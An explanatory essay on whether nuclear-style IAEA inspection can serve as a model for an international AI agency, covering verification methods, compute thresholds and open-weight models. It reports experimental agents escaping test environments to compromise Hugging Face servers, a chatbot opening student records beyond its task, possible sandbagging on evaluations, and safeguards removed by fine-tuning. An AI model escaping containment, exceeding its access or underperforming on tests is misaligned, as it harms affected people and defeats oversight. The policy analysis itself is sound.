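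Diplomacy in 2026 did not restore inspectors' access. The United States and Iran signed an interim accord in June, which Grossi took to mean that inspectors could return, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no such plans. That month, the Board adopted a resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), which repeated that the agency could not rule out diversion to weapons. The vote was 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions.

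On 9 September the Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council, over the opposition of Russia, China and Niger. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely, because Russia and China can veto it and say the referral has no legal basis. Iran argues that the bombing has made safe access "materially impossible". President Pezeshkian said later that month that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

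Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that by November, inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant twice since the February attacks but no other Iranian facility, and that the agency was asking Iran for "incremental steps". The agency was about sixteen months past its one-month goal for highly enriched uranium.

The attacks destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, which two decades of resolutions had not done, but they also ended the agency's detailed knowledge of the most dangerous material in the country. A government that lets inspectors in may now worry, fairly or not, that it is helping to prepare a list of targets.

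### How much credit does the agency deserve?

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Much else has changed since 1963, and scholars disagree about how much inspections helped keep the number down.

Sceptics give most of the credit to alliances and American pressure. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb, but the United States had promised to protect them. South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on the United States for their security, started weapons programmes and gave them up under American pressure. The agency was often late in the hard cases. Libya announced in December 2003, after talks with the United States and Britain, that it would dismantle a programme that inspectors had not found. In 2007 an Israeli air raid destroyed a reactor in Syria that the agency did not know existed. The sceptics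 add that most states with a spotless record never wanted a bomb, so their compliance is poor evidence that inspections work.

The agency's defenders reply that this looks only at states that cheated. Safeguards make it slow and risky to take material from a civilian plant, which would otherwise be the easiest route to a bomb. Iraq had to build a separate and very expensive enrichment programme, and each extra year gave others a chance to notice. Inspections also reassure neighbours. Japan owns tonnes of separated plutonium, and South Korea would find this much harder to accept if it had only Japan's word that none was going into weapons. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other and admit the IAEA, and neither had an American security guarantee comparable to Japan's.

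The disagreement is about what would have happened without inspectors, which nobody can observe. Great-power pressure seems to have mattered more for the few governments that seriously tried to build a bomb, because the agency cannot stop them itself. Inspections probably mattered more for the many countries that could have built one but never began, since each could see that its rivals were not building one either. Pressure and inspections also depend on each other. The United States could threaten Taiwan more credibly when it knew what Taiwan was doing, and the agency's findings on North Korea achieved little until the United States offered a deal.

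Accurate inspection does not necessarily stop a great power that has already decided to act. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States invaded that month, partly on the claim that such a programme existed. American search teams later confirmed that the inspectors had been right.

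## What would an international AI agency inspect?

Most proposals would have an international AI agency inspect the chips used to train frontier models and the data centres that house those chips. The agency would need something comparable to the canisters that nuclear inspectors count and the seals they check. Other proposals would have it examine governments' laws, or only collect reports of accidents.

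### Designs since 2023

The call for an "IAEA for AI" caught on in mid-2023, with support from academics, companies, the Pope and Secretary-General Guterres. According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), nobody offered a substantive design at the time. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, tried to supply one.

His International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier AI, monitor and inspect its development, and help more countries benefit from it. These are the IAEA's three main tasks, transferred to AI. The agency would build on national regulation. In the most developed version, a company planning a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP would take four steps under its own country's law:

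1. It announces the run in advance and submits a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.
2. It shows how it protects the model weights from spies and thieves.
3. Its data centres report how they use their chips, and auditors check the reports.
4. Independent testers examine the model, and the regulator decides whether the company may release it.

The second step alone would give inspectors a lot of work. On a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation, a company at level three could probably stop criminal groups or disloyal employees. Belfield judged in 2024 that no company had reached that level, so an agency that required it then would have failed every developer.

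The agency would make the national rules compatible and check that governments applied them. It would start with simple checks, such as comparing a company's published security policy with what auditors find, and would try out visits to data centres only in its fifth and last phase. Belfield thinks institutions like this may take years or decades to build.

He wants the agency to grow out of two existing arrangements, the network of government AI safety institutes and the series of AI summits. In 2024 the network's members were the United States and ten allies and partners, including the EU's AI Office. China was not a member, though it did attend the summits. An agency that grew mainly out of the network could become good at inspecting friendly countries but never inspect China, the country its members worry about most.

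A second treaty, Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, would supply the sanction by barring states from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. This would be a serious threat to a country that depends on imports, but a much weaker one to the United States, whose companies design most of these chips, and China is already subject to American export controls. China might join to get the chips, but only if it believed that the United States would sell them.

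Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation in 2023. As Belfield describes it, this organisation would certify jurisdictions, whereas his own agency would monitor individual companies and computing facilities. For example, Trager's organisation would check whether a country has a law requiring developers to test powerful models before release, and a regulator able to apply it. Belfield's agency would also check whether a particular company had run the tests.

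Certifying a government takes fewer inspectors and exposes fewer trade secrets than inspecting companies. But a country could have an excellent law and a regulator that doesn't enforce it, and an organisation that never visited companies might not notice. Belfield regards the two designs as points on a spectrum, and a certifier could add spot checks of companies later.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents a 2024 design similar to Trager's. An international body would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopt at least model registration, disclosure, and "tripwires", which are warning signs agreed in advance that trigger a response. States that fell short might lose access to markets. The text appears to be a statement that Western and Chinese scientists signed in Venice. *international dialogues on ai safety* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio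 and Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, among the Venice signatories.

A more drastic option is to have fewer developers to inspect. Belfield explores a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would move frontier training into a few heavily guarded facilities. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions a joint international project with the sole right to some kinds of advanced development. Such a project resembles the Baruch Plan for nuclear energy. Inspectors would still have to make sure nobody else was doing the forbidden work.

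### The proposals of 2026

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for the American and Chinese governments in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Sisson wants the two governments to let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang proposed a ban on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents.

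These depend on restraint and quick communication, and no inspectors count or check anything, so they are not safeguards in the IAEA's sense, despite the headline. The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed on later that month have the same limit. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to help rivals understand each other's actions and intentions, and notes that they lack verification and enforcement. A hotline could still keep a malfunction from starting a war, which an inspectorate might not do.

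The following month, more than 400 scientists from 34 countries proposed a new international body in an open letter. They were responding to several security failures, including one in July in which experimental OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and compromised servers at Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to build AI applications. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet Until They Are* quotes the letter's three recommendations:

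- Organisations that develop, test or deploy models capable of cyberattacks should at first "air gap" them, which means cutting them off from outside networks.
- An international body should set standards for safer ways of giving such models access to the internet, and should record containment failures.
- Developers must report these failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

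The signatories propose a body closer to an air accident investigator than to the IAEA. One of them, the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh, made this comparison and added that countries can share incident reports without adopting identical rules, according to Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026). The letter gives the body no legal authority over any company, so national law would have to require reporting. A developer might leave something out of its report, but the body would sometimes have a second source, because a company whose servers an AI agent has broken into can also report the attack.

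Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that he attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures rather than existential danger. The signatories partly agree, calling some of the breaches "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. LeCun's point is a stronger argument against an agency that licenses training runs than against this one, whose accident register would help other engineers avoid such failures.

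| Design | Members | What it controls | Powers | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organisation (Trager and colleagues, 2023) | States | National regulation | Certify jurisdictions | Refusal of certification |
| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield, 2024) | States, starting with the institutes' network and the summits | Large training runs and data centres | Set standards, monitor, later inspect | No imports of advanced chips |
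| Body of safety authorities (Noema, 2024) | National AI safety authorities | National rules on registration, disclosure and tripwires | Audit regulation, set standards for verification | Possible loss of market access |
| US and Chinese experts' proposals (September 2026) | The United States and China | Military AI, especially near nuclear systems | No agency: red lines and a hotline | None reported |
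| Scientists' letter (October 2026) | Open: the founders would consult governments and experts | Containment of cyber-capable models | Set standards, register failures | Publicity |

Only Belfield's design would require inspectors to find and measure training runs. Whether they could do so depends on how much of a run an outsider can see.

### What a large training run looks like from outside

By 2024 several governments had settled on roughly 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. Suppose a developer does a 10²⁶ FLOP run on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and draw 1.4 kW, including each chip's share of cooling and other equipment.

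10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips

29,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 40 MW

The developer therefore needs about 29,000 advanced chips and 40 MW of power for a little over three months. Belfield equates 5 GW with the power demand of a city of a million people, so 40 MW would supply a town of about 8,000 people.

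This much equipment is hard to overlook. Somebody has to order the chips, ship them and connect them to a large power supply, and the building gives off nearly all of its 40 MW as heat. An outsider with good data could conclude that a large computing facility is operating there. But the power supply and heat wouldn't show whether the chips were being used to train a model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. The outsider also couldn't learn what data the developer used or whether the finished model was dangerous.

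It is also possible to work backwards from electricity to computation:

computation = energy used × operations per unit of energy

In the example, the chips perform about 2.9 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, and the full run uses about 97 million kWh. If inspectors knew the energy exactly but could estimate the chips' efficiency only to within a factor of two, their estimate of the run's total computation would range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They could tell that the run was large, but not whether it exceeded a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

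Larger data centres make this harder. Belfield expected the biggest training runs to need about 5 GW by 2030. At a site of that size, the 40 MW run would use less than 1 per cent of the power, and ordinary fluctuations could easily hide it. The run would finish in about 20 hours if the site could devote all its power to it without losing efficiency. Governments intended to raise their thresholds over time, partly so that they would still cover only a few developers. If the threshold stays low, evidence from outside the building can show inspectors where to go but not whether anyone has broken the rule.

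### Methods and their readiness

Wasil, Reed and colleagues sort ten verification methods by the cooperation they need. A country can use some of them, such as satellite images, on its own. Others require the suspected state to grant access, and the rest require special features in the chips. The table groups these methods with the declarations and model tests from Belfield's design. The last column is a rough judgement, because much of the evidence comes from nuclear inspection, trade control and financial regulation.

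| Method | What it can show | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Location, size and stated use of data centres | Low | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Who holds each advanced chip | Moderate | Record-keeping usable now; automatic tracking needs development |
| Satellite images | Large buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Very low | Usable now |
| Energy data | Approximate scale of computing | Low to moderate | Usable for large sites; precise estimates need research |
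| On-site inspection | Number and type of chips, signs of tampering | High | Usable now for counting |
| Chip-based reporting | Whether chips are doing undeclared work | High, but can conceal the content | Needs research |
| Training records | How the developer made a model | Very high | Audits usable now; proof that records are true needs research |
| Model testing | What a model can do | High | In use, with known gaps |
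| Interviews and whistleblowers | Plans and projects that leave few physical traces | High for those involved | Usable now, given legal protection |

### Finding the data centres and the chips

**Declarations** come first because inspectors need something to compare their findings with. Each state would list its large data centres, who owns them, how many chips they hold and what the chips are used for. This requires no new technology, and companies would reveal little that their electricity suppliers don't already know. However, a state could leave information out of its declaration.

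**A chip registry** would make the list of chips harder to falsify. In Belfield's plan, every advanced chip has a unique number, and the registry records each change of owner. Auditors pick numbers at random and ask the registered owners to show them the chips. Inspectors can count chips individually, as they can the canisters in a plutonium store. Several stages of chip production have so few companies that an agency would need only a handful of them to cooperate. If inspectors could also visit chip factories, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest, they could compare the number of chips made with the number registered.

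The registry would begin with a large gap, because developers already own huge numbers of chips. Until someone found and registered these, an unregistered chip might only be one that predated the registry. Owners would also worry that competitors and foreign governments could use the registry to see how much computing power each company had.

Trade and financial records can fill part of the gap. Customs officers might notice that a country had imported far more chips than its declared data centres could use, and an order for 29,000 would stand out almost anywhere outside the leading AI countries. The United States already monitors weapons exports through its Blue Lantern programme, which checks buyers before a licence is approved and again after delivery. Banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as American banks now report suspected money laundering. These records are most useful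 when chips cross a border, and much less useful for monitoring a country that makes its own.

**Satellite images** don't require the host country's permission. Commercial satellites can distinguish objects less than a metre across, enough to identify specialised cooling units, and infrared cameras can detect the heat from a large number of chips. These methods are well tested. The IAEA uses them, and Open Nuclear Network, a private group, used satellite images to reveal new tunnels at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. However, an image of an AI data centre shows the roof and cooling system but nothing about the software inside. States could make images more useful by agreeing not to interfere with each other's observation, as the United States and Russia did in their nuclear arms treaties.

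**Energy data** can come from grid records or from meters that the operator allows inspectors to install. Economists have questioned China's official growth figures in a similar way, by checking whether electricity consumption grew as fast as the economy reportedly did. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations and that converting them into FLOP needs more research.

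### Going inside

**On-site inspection** gives the agency its first evidence from inside the data centre. Inspectors can count the chips, compare their numbers with the registry and look for tampering. Belfield also proposes that they check the data centre's reports of how it used its chips. A state would have to admit foreign officials to some of its most sensitive facilities, and the operator would worry about exposing its customers' data and its own secrets.

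Inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing by walking through a data centre. Wasil and colleagues say in a note that inspections could probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips kept some kind of activity log. Without one, inspectors can establish that a site is capable of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, but not that it has done one.

**Chip-based reporting** is meant to supply that evidence. In one version, a chip notifies the authorities if somebody uses it for a forbidden purpose. In another, which Belfield takes from work by Shavit, an auditor sends a small mathematical task to randomly selected chips. An idle chip can answer in time, so a late answer may mean that the chip is busy with undeclared work. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, so this method reveals less than a visit.

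An auditor can check a large data centre efficiently by challenging a small random sample of its chips. Suppose an operator reports that 20,000 chips are idle, but 2,000 of them are secretly training a model. If the auditor challenges 50 of the 20,000, the chance of picking only idle ones is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. A late answer would be a reason to look more closely, but not proof, because chips and networks also fail. The method is less helpful for chips that the operator has declared busy, since they are expected to answer late. For those chips, the auditor would need further evidence to tell a training run from ordinary work for customers.

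These tools need more development than the others. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues wrote that it was still unknown how well some of them would work in practice, and called for hardware that resists tampering while protecting privacy. Chips that report on their owners are also a risk, because anyone who took control of the reporting system could learn a great deal about a rival's computing.

**Training records** could show how those chips were used. Developers log their training runs, and inspectors could read the logs along with internal documents and perhaps some of the code. The logs might show the model's size, the data and algorithms used, and the total compute. Satellites can't provide this information, and inspectors would need it to check compliance with any rule about training data or methods.

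The developer writes the logs, so inspectors would have to compare them with independent evidence. If a log records a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP but the building used enough electricity for 10²⁶, the company would have to explain the difference. Customers may have been using the remaining chips, but inspectors would then want to see the records of that work too, so one discrepancy can quickly extend the inspection to a large part of the company's business.

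**Model testing** directly examines how dangerous a model is, which is what the rule is supposed to be about. Government institutes already do it, and Belfield proposes that they test during training as well as afterwards, to find problems before the model is finished. When several institutes agree on how to test biological knowledge, for example, they have in effect written an international standard. Besides the evaluation gap, testing has the practical weakness that it depends on access a government can withdraw. CNA reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration had just lifted its block on American developers giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to their models.

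**Interviews and whistleblowers** can reveal what the other methods miss, such as an instruction to leave a bad result out of a report. Whistleblowers need protection from dismissal and a safe way to contact the agency. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews with staff. If inspectors routinely speak to many employees, being interviewed does not mark anyone as an informer.

Financial rewards can also encourage whistleblowers. The American securities regulator pays them between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' funds at the bank Merrill Lynch, which paid a settlement of $415 million. An international agency would find this hard to copy because it could not fine companies. It would have to ask its members to fund rewards for information that might embarrass them. Even a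 large reward may attract nobody in a country where speaking to foreign inspectors could lead to prison.

### Combining the methods

Wasil and colleagues compare a good regime to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which one layer covers the holes in another. Suppose that satellites have a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, customs records 30 per cent and whistleblowers 20 per cent. If the three methods fail independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34 per cent. Together they have about a 66 per cent chance of finding it, compared with 40 per cent for satellites alone.

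These numbers are invented, and assuming the methods are independent is generous, since a government that controls its press and its borders may weaken several at once. More importantly, the methods must all cover the same kind of violation. Better satellites do not stop a developer from submitting one model for testing and releasing another. Since a regime is only about as good as its weakest point, an agency with money for one more method should spend it on a kind of violation that no current method covers.

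That favours adopting inspection methods in a different order from the one in which the technology is maturing. Satellite images and declarations are cheap, available and the least controversial, so an agency could easily add more of them. But for a rule on testing, the weak point in verification would still be inside the company.

### Checking a model without taking it

Close testing risks exposing the developer's model weights and the inspectors' test questions. The secure hardware that Scher and Thiergart discuss could protect both, if engineers can make it strong enough to keep out a well-resourced state.

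In a simple version, the test would go like this:

1. Both sides examine the program that will run the test and agree that it does nothing else.
2. The developer loads the weights onto the secure machine, and the inspectors load their questions.
3. The program puts the questions to the model and scores its answers.
4. The machine releases the scores, then erases the weights and the questions.

The inspectors must also confirm that the model they tested is the one the company uses. They could later put similar questions to the public version and compare its answers, though any differences may come from legitimate updates. If the company uses the model only internally, they would need the training records and the chips' activity logs instead.

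Privacy also limits what inspectors can learn. A score of 30 out of 100 on dangerous biology questions could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it detected the test and answered less well than it could. To find out which, inspectors might want to read the full answers or study the model's internal activity, as the Panel describes, but either would reveal more of what the company is trying to protect. An agreement would therefore have to specify how much access each kind of risk justifies.

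Some knowledge should probably not be shared with an international team. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, recommends that the United States and China discuss how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. But it thinks neither side should share the specialist biological knowledge it feeds into models or explain how it gets them to disclose sensitive data. A good test of whether a model can help make biological weapons can also reveal what matters in making them.

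To avoid this, each country's own institute could run the most sensitive tests and give the agency only the results. Belfield expects institutes to share results confidentially with partners and publish them with some details removed. The agency would then have to trust the institute, a return to Trager's approach of certifying governments. Allies may accept that, but rivals would have reason to suspect that an institute might go easy on its own country's leading company, and for them the secure machine would be worth its cost and inconvenience.

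Governments need to test such arrangements before relying on them. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team tries to defeat a verification system so that its designers can improve it, and Belfield calls for pilot projects on inspections that do not leak information. Two friendly countries could start with a single data centre. The operator would secretly stage an undeclared training run on some days, and the inspectors would have to identify those days. Afterwards, the operator would try to find out what the inspectors had learned about its legitimate work. The results would give negotiators a detection rate, a rate of false accusations and a list of leaks, which they would need before putting such inspections in a treaty.

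Testing can also go wrong. In several of the incidents behind the scientists' letter, models escaped from badly isolated test environments and reached outside systems. An agency that collected the most capable cyber models for testing would run the same risk, and its mistakes would immediately be an international matter. It would have to keep those models off the internet, as the signatories ask developers to do, and report its own containment failures.

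## Does the comparison with nuclear inspection hold for general-purpose AI?

The comparison with nuclear inspection holds fairly well for an agency that monitors the few companies training frontier models, but it fails for one that tries to permanently prevent everyone else from acquiring a dangerous ability, because the computing power needed for any given ability keeps falling.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both held up the IAEA as a guiding example, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. In September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* published a critique of the comparison, which Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, carried in Russian. The critics regard nuclear history as a source of inspiration but not a template. They argue that inspectors can track nuclear material far more easily than the components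 of AI, that private firms build AI and almost every industry uses it, and that no catastrophe has yet turned fear into political action. They also think the nuclear regime succeeded less than its admirers believe.

### Anyone can copy a model

Nuclear accounting depends on stolen material being missing from the store, so a theft of 8 kg of plutonium leaves the store 8 kg short. A thief who copies a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Whoever holds the copy can adapt it and pass it on for almost nothing. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian summary of the critique, makes this last point near the top.

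Adapting a model can be very cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. They did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights secret does not fully protect a model. OpenAI can monitor or close that service, but nobody can do the same for a copy downloaded to someone else's computer. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and people could run compressed versions of some of them at home.

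The main reply is that inspectors should count chips, because training a frontier model takes a lot of them and a lot of power. Belfield points out that the chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He thinks an agency could focus on the world's five to ten biggest companies. Copied weights also need chips to run. A single user needs only a few, but serving millions of people takes a data centre.

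By December 2025, according to Gomes, the US Department of Justice had dismantled a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. The 10²⁶ FLOP training run in the earlier example needs 29,000 chips for 100 days, so the smuggled chips would take about a year and a half to complete it. On these figures, smuggling on that scale would not produce a competitor to the leading companies.

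Belfield's reply therefore works for the first developer to reach a new ability, but less well for later ones. He concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

### The falling cost of a given ability

Algorithms do improve. Developers find better ways to train, so each year they need less compute to build a model of the same ability. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* every year, then after *t* years:

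compute needed = compute needed today ÷ *g*ᵗ

The table applies this to a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, with the same chips as before and 100 days of training.

| Years from now | Compute if it falls threefold a year | Chips | Compute if it falls sixfold a year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
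| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

After three years, the 5,300 smuggled chips could do the job in 20 days at the slower rate and in under three days at the faster one.

The site would also be much harder to spot. The original run draws 40 MW, while 1,100 chips draw about 1.5 MW and 130 chips about 0.2 MW. Newer chips would need even less. Gomes quotes a Stanford University estimate that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by 40 per cent a year, or about 2.7-fold in three years, which would cut the two smaller figures to roughly 550 kW and 70 kW. The run would then use as much power as about 110 or 14 people respectively, instead of a town of 8,000, and no satellite would pick it out.

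These rates are very uncertain, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, cautioned in December 2025. Researchers have to infer them by comparing models, and companies rarely disclose how much compute they used. The uncertainty matters for planning, because a yearly rate of six rather than three makes an eightfold difference after three years, but even the slower rate would soon make any fixed threshold ineffective. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model below that threshold after about 25 months at the slower rate, or 15 months at the faster one.

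A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but it would cover more and more harmless models and small companies. Governments have planned to raise their thresholds instead. A threshold can follow either a particular ability or the frontier, and an agency of realistic size could manage only the second.

Even at the frontier, the size of a training run has become a poor guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. Inspectors who examined only record-breaking runs would have studied GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable GPT-5.

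But both models came from the same company, which was easy to find. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. An agency that followed this approach would have monitored OpenAI throughout, whichever model used more compute. But it would miss a small firm that fine-tuned a downloaded model to design pathogens, so this approach could not be the only safeguard.

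Large developers are still worth monitoring as AI training becomes more efficient, because they benefit from the efficiency gains too. If a leading company has 100 times as many chips as a smaller rival and both know the same methods, it can put 100 times as much compute into its next model. New dangers will therefore probably appear first at the companies with the most chips, even as old ones take less compute to reproduce. A small company that found a much better method and kept it secret would be an exception. Efficiency gains thus make it harder to control an ability permanently, but an agency could still detect it early and warn others.

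### How much time early warning buys

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If inspectors found in January that a closed model could break into hospital networks, hospitals would have until roughly May before anyone could download a similar model. That is enough time to repair much of the affected software, but hardly enough to develop a vaccine against a new pathogen. The four-month lag is an average, and some abilities will spread sooner.

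In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that open-source models will eventually pose today's frontier risks unless somebody intervenes. The obvious intervention is to apply the testing rule to open-weight developers before they publish their models. Inspectors could find the leading open-weight developers in much the same way as closed ones, because both train on large numbers of chips.

An AI agreement would be difficult because every government with such a developer would have to take part. In January 2025, while the United States was restricting China's access to chips, China's DeepSeek released R1, a model that it claimed could rival the leading closed systems. A country that stayed out would weaken an AI agreement more than it would weaken the nuclear regime. India stayed outside the NPT and built a bomb, but that did not give other countries one. If a country outside an AI agreement let its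 developers publish a dangerous model, anyone could download it the same day.

### Would controls repeat the inequality of the nuclear order?

An AI agreement built on denying chips or weights could divide countries into haves and have-nots, as the NPT did, and access to computing is already very unequal. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres that rent out computing, in only 39 countries. Only 30 of those countries had regions with the chips that AI needs. China and the United States had 49 such regions between them, and the rest of the world had 52. The researchers call countries with none a "Compute Desert".

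For a country without such chips, a downloaded model is often the only AI system it can adapt to its own languages and run without sending data abroad. Cheap access through a foreign company's servers is a poor substitute, because the company or its government can cut the country off. Gomes argues that restrictions would take this option away and make the world less safe, because users would turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers in countries with looser rules, where nobody could monitor them.

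His evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase the overall danger. The smuggling case doesn't show how many buyers gave up. In a survey by the consultancy Gartner, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff used forbidden public AI tools, but this is weak evidence of how governments or terrorists would behave.

Gomes distinguishes three policies. The first restricts access without offering an alternative, which he thinks would drive users out of sight. The second combines restrictions with an alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service, and would keep more users in view. He prefers the third, in which models circulate widely but chips check and record what people run on them, under an international body partly like the IAEA. This would be fairer, but it has a serious gap. The small models he wants poor countries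 to have can run on ordinary computers already in use, which have no such chips. He recognises the problem of older hardware, which may take many years to replace.

The inequality objection is strong against Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. Rich countries with experienced regulators would qualify first, and they would presumably write the tests. The objection is much weaker against an agency that inspects the largest developers. The recognised nuclear powers largely escape inspection under the NPT, but this agency would do most of its inspecting in the United States and China, and countries with no large developer would have almost nothing to declare.

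### Private companies build it

When governments laid the foundations of the nuclear order in the mid-1950s, states held most of the risky technology, whereas companies now lead in AI. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* lists this difference among the popular arguments against the comparison. Nuclear weapons also have nothing comparable to the public release of a model. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* notes that only the president can order a nuclear launch in the United States, but the head of a private company can decide to release a model that criminals may later use to harm millions of people.

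Private ownership of AI is a weak legal objection to the comparison. The IAEA has inspected privately run plants for decades, because states make their companies comply. A state can only do so if it has a law and a regulator at home. This is one reason to agree with LaRoche and Panda (2026), who argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks.

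The objection is stronger when it concerns speed. A reprocessing plant does much the same work for decades, while an AI company may change its training methods several times a year and lose customers if it waits for an inspector. Its competitors would also like to know those methods. Inspectors would need to work inside the company more or less permanently, as they do at the largest nuclear plants, and learn new methods as they appear. If they had to negotiate each visit, the methods they inspected would always be out of date.

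### Danger depends on how people use a model

Nuclear technology has fairly few uses, and the danger of its most hazardous materials is known. Roughly eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb, whoever owns it. AI has no equivalent unit, since the same model weights can help a nurse write notes and a criminal write malware, and a model may become more dangerous when someone connects it to new tools. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) described the catastrophic risks of nuclear weapons as comparatively well understood, and those of AI as uncertain, changing and more widely spread across military and civilian life.

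An international agency could focus on a model's abilities before anyone uses it, since a few, such as helping to build a biological weapon, are dangerous in almost anyone's hands. It could leave the use of AI in hospitals and banks to health and banking regulators, which already supervise those places and understand them better. Nuclear inspectors make a similar choice when they track plutonium but leave hospital X-ray machines to national authorities.

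This division of work answers the complaint that AI is everywhere, but it does not solve the measurement problem. The agency would still need to test for those few abilities, and such tests have weaknesses.

August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, offers a way to learn about danger without measuring it in advance. While reviewing a university's chatbot, August, an auditor of AI systems, found that it had started opening students' personal records. It did not need them, since it was meant to answer general questions about things like the academic calendar. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record. The EU's AI Act would not have required a report, because its duty to report serious incidents does not cover such a chatbot.

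August proposes three legal requirements:

- Developers register frontier models before deploying them.
- They report incidents by a fixed legal deadline.
- Independent auditors examine the environments in which developers test models, as well as the finished products.

Auditing the test environments would fill a gap. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during testing, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered the break-in. August writes that teams inside OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company knew.

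None of the three requirements needs an agreed scale of how dangerous a model is or obliges a developer to slow down. August thinks a pause is unlikely because no company or country can risk stopping first. The term "incident" would still need a careful definition. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly looking into tens of thousands of incidents, and an agency that received every one could easily overlook the few that mattered. Her plan also offers less than nuclear safeguards do, because an incident report describes what has already gone wrong. If the model's weights are public by then, the developer can do little about it.

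### Governments disagree about the threat, and nothing has forced them to agree

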